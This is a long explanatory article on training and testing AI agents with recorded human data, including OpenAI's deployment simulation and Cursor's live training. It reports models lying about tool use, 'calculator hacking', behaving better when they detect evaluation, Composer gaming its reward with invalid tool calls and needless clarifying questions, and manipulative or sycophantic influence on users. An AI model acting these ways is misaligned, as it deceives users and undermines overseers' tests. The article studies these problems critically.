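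The higher score could have come from better cooking rather than influence. To check, the researchers paired each agent with a scripted partner that ignored the agent and always picked up onions. All the agents then scored about the same, so the new agent was no better at its own part of the job. Its advantage with people probably came from changing what they did. The control doesn't show how long that change lasts, and although Hong and colleagues call the influence long-term, they measured it only within games of 400 steps.

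### Live testing and the risks of influence

Hong and colleagues started from the premise that live experiments on people may be unsafe, but they still needed live people to test whether their agents worked. The records couldn't show how a person would react to an agent that leaves plates around or stands in the way. The test was much safer than live training would have been in a riskier task, because each agent's policy was fixed and at worst people would make a few fewer soups. Developers could also train a therapy chatbot on records, but their first test on people would be far more dangerous.

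The researchers call the ability to influence people a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows something its partner doesn't can act as a coach, but one with the wrong objective can use the same methods to make people worse off. Their example is recommender systems that waste people's time. In the cooking game both players share the score, so steering the partner towards tomatoes helps the partner too, but a shop and its customers don't always have the same interests. Levine and colleagues list a chatbot that persuades people to buy a product among the natural uses of offline RL, and *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) applies offline RL to asking for charitable donations and to mental health support.

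Developers could not prevent feedback gaming just by removing manipulative conversations from the records. The cooking agent combined two harmless moments from its data into the plate trick, and a sales agent trained offline could build a manipulative tactic the same way, even if nobody in its data used one.

### Learning from pharmacists' conversations

Conversation is harder for offline RL than a game with six possible actions, because almost any sentence is a possible action and most sentences are not in the records. Researchers therefore often simplify the problem. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes a method close to cloning, in which recorded conversations with higher rewards are given more weight in training.

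Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, wanted a chatbot to question patients as a pharmacist would before recommending a medicine. They used 2,000 real conversations between pharmacists and patients, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. They looked at what had happened later in each conversation instead of learning a value function, which is often unstable with offline data.

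At each turn, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the important information that the pharmacist went on to obtain. The chatbot then proposes several questions. A question that precisely targets something on the list gets 1 point, a relevant but less precise one gets half a point, and an irrelevant one gets nothing. The chatbot must also decide whether to continue or stop, and it gets credit for its question only if this decision is right. For example, if the pharmacist later learned that the patient had a fever, asking about temperature now would earn full credit, even if the pharmacist asked about something else first.

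| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | Cloning the pharmacists | Trained with these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that precisely target missing information | 13% | 8% | 41% |
| Stops when it has all the information | 16% | 74% | 93% |

Cloning taught the chatbot when to stop but made its questions worse. The improvement from the new rewards may be somewhat overstated, because the same language model supplied the scores for both training and testing.

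Wei and colleagues later trained a larger model on more than 100 times as much data and deployed it in a medication service with thousands of users a day. In a four-week live A/B test, it obtained complete information in 93% of cases, and 88% of its questions were good. Conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in past records of a similar service run by people. The higher purchase rate is a commercial success, but it doesn't show whether patients got the right medicine, since a chatbot that recommended medicine too readily could also raise sales.

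The chatbot also learned the pharmacists' habits. They tended to finish their questions in three to five turns, so it does too. If pharmacists often forgot to ask about allergies, the chatbot would learn to leave this out. The researchers suggest penalizing the chatbot for missing such a question, but this requires somebody to know which questions the experts forget.

### Missing actions

CQL avoids actions missing from the records, which is usually safer but can make the program miss a better option. If silence had been the best choice in the tutoring example, the program would still have learned to avoid it.

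*Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a 2026 study of herbal prescriptions, recommends only treatment levels that doctors had used. Its researchers acknowledge that the estimated values of rare treatments still depend on prediction rather than clinical evidence.

Rare actions are a problem even in large datasets. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, applied CQL to the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to see whether it could choose drugs better than doctors had. The doctors had chosen the most common of six options for 59% of patients and the rarest for 1.7%, or about 760 people. That is a small sample for learning which patients the rarest option suited, because each patient's record has 421 features.

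### Unrecorded reasons for people's choices

Records of human interactions often leave out people's reasons for acting as they did. Suppose human tutors can hear when a pupil is frustrated and tend to give frustrated pupils the answer, but the transcript contains only the words. Of 100 frustrated pupils, 80 get the answer and 20 get a hint, while of 100 calm pupils, 20 get the answer and 80 get a hint.

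| Pupils who finish the lesson | After the answer | After a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 50% | 40% |
| Calm | 90% | 80% |
| All pupils, as the transcripts show them | 58% | 72% |

In this example, giving the answer helps both kinds of pupil finish the lesson. But most pupils who got the answer were already frustrated, and so more likely to quit, which means an agent trained on the transcripts would learn to give hints instead. Statisticians call this *confounding*. CQL doesn't prevent it, because both actions are common in the records. More transcripts would only make the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion.

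Rhee shows how confounding can make an agent look better than it is. The main reward was based on patients' disability three months after their stroke, which depends heavily on how ill they were to begin with. With one version of the reward, the agent appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and rewarded the agent only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. After a similar correction for early deterioration, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291).

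Both figures are small, since one point on the seven-level disability scale corresponds to 0.167. The correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but this would not change the conclusion. The doctors in these hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, so an agent may have had little to improve.

The same question applies to other medical studies. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, another 2026 study, applied CQL to 3,070 patients and checked the result on 372 from a different database. Patients for whom the agent predicted a higher reward were more likely to survive. That could mean its treatment recommendations are good, but it would also happen if the agent had only learned to recognise which patients were less ill.

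Rhee could correct for how ill patients were because the hospitals had recorded it. Researchers can't correct for something missing from the records, but they can calculate how strong its effect would have to be to explain a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a commentary for doctors, discusses a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. An RL model recommended when to start the drug vasopressin, and the study projected that following its recommendations would reduce the odds of death by 19%. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if it was linked to both the treatment and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46. A doctor's bedside impression of a patient could plausibly have an effect of that size.

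### People who have since changed

Recorded data can become outdated. Rhee started with 129,033 patients but left about two-thirds of them out of the main analysis, because a new guideline in 2018 had changed how Korean doctors prescribed these drugs. Excluding them made the data more relevant to current practice but left fewer examples of each treatment.

*HeartSteps*, an app that encourages people to be more active, has gone through several versions, and its researchers used data from each to design the next. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), they found the earlier data useful but couldn't assume it would exactly represent the new users, who were different people. The best action for the same person can also change over time, as when a reminder to go for a walk works in the first week but may be annoying by the tenth.

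Introducing the agent can also make the records out of date. Hong and colleagues recorded people playing with other people, and Wei and colleagues used patients' conversations with human pharmacists. A patient may answer a pharmacist's question about alcohol differently when a chatbot asks it. After using the chatbot a few times, people may also learn which answers get them the medicine they want, and records from before its launch would not show this.

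### Consent to reuse

Using recorded data spares people from new experiments, but the people in a dataset may not have agreed to have their data used to train an agent. The hospitals in Rhee's study had obtained written consent from patients or their representatives to use their data for research, and an ethics board approved the new analysis. The terms of that consent and privacy rules prevent Rhee from publishing the individual records, so other researchers must apply for access to check the results.

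Wei and colleagues published their 2,000 pharmacy conversations for anyone to download. In their ethics statement, they say that the datasets are public and that the research involved no human subjects, although the conversations came from real patients and the researchers tested the finished model on live users. They do not say there whether the patients had agreed to the reuse.

Consent is also harder to define when the data will train an agent. A customer may be happy for a shop to keep a chat in case of a complaint, and may not mind if researchers count how often people ask about refunds. Agreeing to those uses doesn't mean agreeing to let the shop use the chat to learn how to influence other customers. Removing names protects the customer's privacy but doesn't protect the people the agent will try to influence.

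## Testing a new system on recorded conversations

Hong and colleagues trained their cooking agents on recorded data but still needed live players to find out whether the agents worked. Researchers can also use recorded data for part of that testing. They can reweight old interactions to estimate how a new policy would have performed, or have a new model write the next reply in a real recorded conversation.

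### Reweighting old records

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data gathered under an older policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) lists education, health care and dialogue systems among the fields where people want such an estimate before they deploy a policy.

The standard method is *importance weighting*. If the new policy would take some action more often than the old one did, the recorded cases of that action count for more. Each case gets the weight π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's.

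The human tutors in the conservative Q-learning example gave a hint 80% of the time, which earned 3 points on average, and the answer 20% of the time, which earned 2. Suppose a new policy would give each half the time. Every recorded hint then counts 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times, and every recorded answer 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times. With 100 records, the estimate is

(80 × 0.625 × 3 + 20 × 2.5 × 2) / 100 = 2.5 points,

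which is what a policy that gives hints and answers equally often would earn. No pupil had to try it.

When a lesson contains several decisions, the weights multiply:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ, with wᵢ = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

n is the number of recorded lessons, Rᵢ is the total reward in lesson i, and ∏ means multiplying the ratios for every step t. The estimate is right on average as long as the researchers know the old policy's probabilities and the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take. The tutors never stayed silent, so researchers can't reweight the recorded lessons to evaluate a policy that stays silent.

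A method that is right on average can still give a single estimate that is far off. Suppose the old policy chose between a hint and the answer by tossing a coin at each of ten points in a lesson, and the new policy always gives a hint. On average, one lesson in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches the new policy throughout, so about ten of 10,000 recorded lessons match. Each of those gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get zero. If 60% of pupils would pass the final test under the new policy, the estimate will typically be off by about 25 percentage points. If ten lessons match and all ten pupils pass, the estimate is 102%.

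Researchers can avoid impossible figures like that by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, but the result is still based on only about ten pupils. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this problem the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps.

The method works better when the two policies are similar. If the old policy gives a hint 50% of the time and the new one 60%, then by a standard approximation 10,000 ten-step records are about as informative as 6,800 records collected with the new policy. If each record has 100 steps, the equivalent number falls to about 200.

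A *doubly robust* estimator reduces the problem by adding a model that predicts rewards, as in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019). It starts with the model's prediction of how the new policy would do, then uses the weighted records to correct that prediction. Suppose pupils usually score about 6 points and the model's predictions are usually off by half a point. A weight of 1,024 then multiplies an error of 0.5 instead of a score of 6, so chance has much less effect on the result. The method is called doubly robust because, in its basic version, the estimate is right on average if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are right. The correction still relies only on the lessons that match the new policy, even if there are only ten.

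These methods don't help much with a chatbot that can write anything, because a new model will rarely give the exact reply in the record. A few replies would get enormous weights, and almost all the rest would get weights near zero.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Developers of chatbots can instead keep what the user wrote and have the new model write the reply, as OpenAI did with old forum posts in its persuasion test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to ordinary ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. Two of the researchers, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had earlier used the simulated therapy users to study feedback gaming.

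The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in use. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 how mortgages work and then asked for the monthly payment on a particular loan. The researchers keep both questions and GPT-5.2's first answer, and delete everything after the second question. The unreleased model, GPT-5.4, then answers the second question. The user never sees this answer, so it can't harm them.

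An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then write fixed grading instructions for each kind they want to track, and another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses these to grade the replies. If it finds one kind of misbehaviour in 40 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking grades the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the rate it finds with the forecast.

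The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hateful or sexual material, and encouragement of unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The other nine mostly involved deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

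The same grader makes both measurements, so a good forecast shows only that the researchers can predict the grader's judgments. If the grader misses a subtle lie both before and after the release, neither measurement includes it.

### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared this test with the simulation on 13 cases, over three releases, in which some kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 (54%).

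Thirteen cases is a small number, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models had produced any in response to those prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without the extremism cases, the simulation still does better, scoring nine out of ten against seven out of ten for the prompts. It also produces a rate, which the difficult prompts can't do directly because they are much harder than what most people type.

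According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

When the researchers later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it successfully detected one new behaviour, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. The model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it were searching for something. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

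### Where the forecasts failed

A much simpler way to forecast is to assume that nothing will change. The researchers preregistered a comparison with this method for GPT-5.4, publishing the hypothesis and the scoring rule before they looked at the outcomes. They scored each forecast based on the probability it had given to the number of cases that later occurred, then averaged over all 20 behaviours.

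The simulation did not beat the guess (p = 0.66). It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The figures that Williams and colleagues give for each behaviour show why. Some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, and so the guess for GPT-5.4 | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
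| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that invented facts would become half as common, but they became more common. The scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours, so this error alone put the simulation behind overall.

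The largest error was on calculator hacking, where the forecast was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that the habit had almost disappeared, when it had become three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

They point out that the simulation did better where it mattered more. It came closer than the guess for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This is a fair defence of the method, but it is less useful to a developer deciding on a release, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

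The GPT-5.4 forecasts also weren't all made before the release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes, one of which was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts at 74 instead of 267.7 and made the guess of no change look worse than it was. The simulation didn't significantly beat that guess in either set, or after the corrections.

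The corrected forecasts did beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this as a confirmed result.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't run the model the way ChatGPT does, or because people talked to the older model about different things or in a different way. The researchers separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own conversations. The model and conversations now matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. They measured the effect of the older conversations by comparing this rerun with the original simulation, which used conversations with GPT-5.2.

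Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, the rerun gives 10, and the original simulation gave 15. The environment lowers the rate by a factor of three, and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.5. Because these errors partly cancel, the forecast is too low by only a factor of two, which can make the method seem more accurate than it is.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this.

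The mix of conversations also matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI adjusts its instructions to a model after release. The researchers used conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

### Simulating tools for a coding agent

The environment is harder to reproduce when the agent does more than talk. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. If developers test an unreleased agent on live systems, it could delete or leak data during a test meant to detect that risk.

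Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to its coding agent. When the new agent ran a command, the simulator wrote the output the computer would probably have returned. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated version of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier commands and their outputs, and read-only access to the network. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

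A computer is easier to imitate than a person in one respect. The simulator can often run the command on the copied code and report the true result, but there is no equivalent way to get a customer's true response.

### Evaluation awareness

Some models recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports that a model covertly did harmful things more often when researchers suppressed this awareness, and less often when they increased it. Awareness therefore seems to affect what models do as well as what they write.

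Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, their term for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Purpose-built tests |
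|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The top figure in the middle row comes almost entirely from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, in which the model mentioned being evaluated 44% of the time. In eight of the 15 tests in that group, it never mentioned this. The first row is more consistent, and nearly every purpose-built test was easy to recognise.

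The copy of the model identified tests mostly from obvious clues, such as a question written like an exam or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Real conversations seldom contain these clues, and their prompts lack the telltale habits of simulated users. When the copy misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the chatbot informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

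The advantage looks smaller with a newer model that uses tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

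OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better result by leaving out the tasks in which either model had shown it. Astra still had about 57% fewer of the serious flags. This makes awareness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning. The same document reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

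OpenAI puts more trust in another check, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. But Astra may be better at telling the two apart.

In Apollo's purpose-built tests, 41% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting, and 51% at the highest, included a statement that it was in an evaluation. Apollo said because of this, the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

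### Effects that build over many turns

The method's main limit is that the recorded user can't respond to the new reply. Suppose someone asked the old model whether to quit their job, it advised them to wait, and they wrote back to complain about its caution. If the new model tells them to quit at once, that complaint no longer makes sense. The test has to stop after one reply, or a simulated user has to take over.

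Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in early experiments, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. Their breakdown of the errors is consistent with this. The forecasts used conversations that GPT-5.2 had shaped, while real conversations with GPT-5.4 contained its own earlier replies and people's reactions to them. For these 20 behaviours, that difference never changed a rate by a factor of more than about 2.5.

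But the grader scores one reply at a time, both before and after the release, so it would miss a harm that no single reply reveals, and the forecast would still look accurate. A chatbot may do nothing wrong by taking the user's side in one quarrel, but if it does so in every conversation for weeks, the user may come to find other people difficult to deal with. A grader for flattery might have caught the most blatant replies from the GPT-4o update, but replaying single turns could not have shown how a month of such replies would affect someone.

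OpenAI still uses simulated users to test long conversations, because it says some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. In its tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, each simulated user responds to what the model says, and a grader checks every reply. OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so their failure rates don't show how often ordinary users run into trouble. Forecasting slow harm among ordinary users would require both long conversations and realistic failure rates, but tests on real prompts give realistic rates only for single replies.

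### Rare failures

Replaying conversations makes it much cheaper to look for rare harm, but it can still miss the rarest failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. A system that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail this way about ten times daily.

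Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for this with importance weighting again. If risky conversations make up 1% of real use but half of the sample, each failure found in them gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. OpenAI has since introduced a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth grading. Neither approach would find a danger that depends on a new ability if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use that ability.

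### Privacy and what the sample leaves out

The conversations came from real people, some of whom had presumably told ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else. The researchers used only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the evaluations, and the researchers published only overall rates and comparisons.

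They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations held through other companies' software. These choices protect people but also change the sample. Someone who wants to discuss an affair or a crime may well choose a temporary chat, and the forecasts don't cover what the model would say there. For a technical reason, the sample also has no conversations with attached files.

Outsiders can't check any of this, because OpenAI can't share the conversations. A regulator or a university that wants to test a model on realistic prompts has to get the prompts elsewhere.

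### WildChat as a public substitute

WildChat, the collection of conversations used to train UserLM, is one such source, and anyone can download it. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and the users explicitly agreed to have their anonymised conversations collected and published. This is clearer consent than a setting in an account.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is weak for choosing between two models, but better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old.

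Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, singled out six behaviours they considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The errors in the estimates for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little that would prompt such behaviour. In about two-thirds of the conversations they used, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

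Outside testers also usually can't see a model's reasoning, though it helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But for concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because the reply alone often doesn't reveal that the model had doubts.

A public collection also lets researchers compare models from companies that would never exchange their users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag any apparent misalignment in the responses. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 models were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97).

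This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more mundane explanation, that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on everyday faults such as made-up facts and poor judgement about what to refuse. They don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI model used as the judge may be biased towards other OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the older o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

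## Live training that happens anyway, and its safeguards

Recorded data can't show how a user would react to a new reply, and simulated users may react in ways no real person would. Some companies avoid both problems by training on live interactions with the people who use their products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how this works at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

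### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer, the model behind the agent, learns mainly in simulated coding environments. These can be very realistic because a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but it is much harder to simulate the person who directs the agent and judges its work. Jackson and colleagues consider simulated users promising, but say that such users always introduce some error.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from sessions with the current version. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and an algorithm calculates how to adjust the model. The developers then run automated tests to check that the new version isn't noticeably worse, and release it if it passes. A cycle takes about five hours.

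This speed keeps the data fresh. Responses to an older version could reflect behaviour the model no longer has, and this same distribution shift makes offline training difficult. Even with fresh data, the reward is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before replies fell by 10.3%. The improvements are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error. The company has since released Composer 2.5, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes.

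Cursor had already used live training for Tab, which suggests code as the user types. Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 in the same situations, and users would still accept about 25. They would reject about 54 instead of 75, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

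### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer often has to call a tool to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. A model can learn this even when the invalid calls are left out of its training data. Updates that make failed attempts less likely make everything else more likely, including invalid calls, and no update made those less likely again. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

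Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored a risky edit over another question, so Composer edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

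### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to game its reward, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with there. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect "a bug report".

This is plausible for errors that users notice. In a simulation that rewards code for passing its tests, an agent could score well by deleting a test that fails. In live training, a programmer who saw the deletion would probably undo it and complain, which would lower the reward.

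Cursor's two examples support the claim less well. Broken calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected training. For the clarifying questions, Cursor credits its monitoring rather than complaints. Jackson and colleagues' argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both cases arose because it did not.

The claim is weakest for flattery. If Composer praised a bad design and then built it, a pleased user might keep the code and send no complaint, which would improve both of Cursor's measures of satisfaction. Users also seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in an A/B test.

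Delayed harm can also go unnoticed. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a security flaw is discovered a week later, the edit may already have counted as a success, and Cursor could have released more than 30 newer versions. Feedback can be even more limited in code completion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as a success if the user presses Tab within ten seconds. Cursor expects its agents to work for hours between messages in future, so users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should make the feedback more informative, but it would still miss a flaw that takes a week to appear.

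Jackson and colleagues don't mention consent, and the EU's consent rules for real-world tests generally cover only high-risk systems that are not yet on the market. The best defence of Cursor's approach is that most mistakes do little harm because a programmer can inspect an edit and undo it, but someone in crisis who gets advice from a chatbot has no such protection.

### Oralytics and its simulated brushers

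Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, also trained on live users in a clinical trial. The participants consented, and an ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles approved the trial. Participants used an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send them a prompt an hour before they usually brushed. A prompt might give feedback on their brushing or offer a chance to win a gift. The algorithm updated its policy every Sunday.

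The researchers registered the trial in November 2022 (*Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, 2022). They had to choose the algorithm before the trial began, because changing it partway through would have undermined the results.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used simulation to compare candidate algorithms in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*. Their data came from an earlier study that recorded 32 people's toothbrushing for 28 days without sending prompts. They fitted a model to each person's habits, including the roughly 40% of occasions when people didn't brush. The data didn't show how anyone would respond to a prompt, so experts suggested plausible effects.

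The researchers compared six algorithms. Each used either a simple linear model of brushing time or a more complex one that allowed for missed sessions, and learned from the data of one person, a group of four, or all 72 simulated participants. They ran 100 simulated trials of each algorithm in four settings, which differed in whether people responded to prompts alike and whether their habits changed over time.

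The linear model that learned from everyone came first in all four settings, both on average and for people who brushed less than most, although the researchers had expected the complex model to do best. In one setting, it averaged 101.3 seconds of brushing per session, compared with 97.2 when the same model learned separately for each person. It beat the complex model that learned from everyone by only about half a second, roughly the margin of error. The simulation therefore gave a good reason to pool people's data but only a weak one to prefer the linear model, which the researchers also liked because it was easier to update reliably.

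After the trial, the researchers built a new simulation from the participants' own data. Pooling still did better, by 69.7 seconds to 69.4, but its advantage had shrunk from about four seconds to a third of a second. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the measure of brushing was somewhat different. The researchers also assumed that a prompt could never make anyone brush less, so the new simulation could not have revealed that kind of harm.

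### Limits on the Oralytics algorithm

The algorithm could only choose whether to send a prompt, and people had written all the prompts. It kept a range of plausible estimates of how much a prompt would help in the current situation. It was more likely to send one when more of these estimates were positive.

The researchers kept this probability away from 0 and 1, and their 2022 plan limited it to between 35% and 75%. Under that plan, someone whom prompts never helped would still have received about 49 over the trial's 140 decisions, but the limits would let the algorithm keep learning and let researchers use the records to evaluate other policies. They would also keep the importance weight of any single decision from exceeding 4. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives the same two reasons for limiting the probabilities in an exercise app. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term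 Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses similar limits and sets the probability according to how many models in a group recommend sending a suggestion.

The reward was the brushing score minus a penalty for prompts that might wear people out. The penalty applied when someone already brushing well had received many recent prompts, and a further penalty applied to anyone who had received too many. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) also describes a pilot with ten people and daily staff checks for too many or too few prompts.

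If the algorithm failed, the app used a schedule of prompts already stored on the participant's phone. If the system couldn't produce a new schedule, it chose at random, with even odds, whether to send each prompt. The system also left malformed data out of the weekly update.

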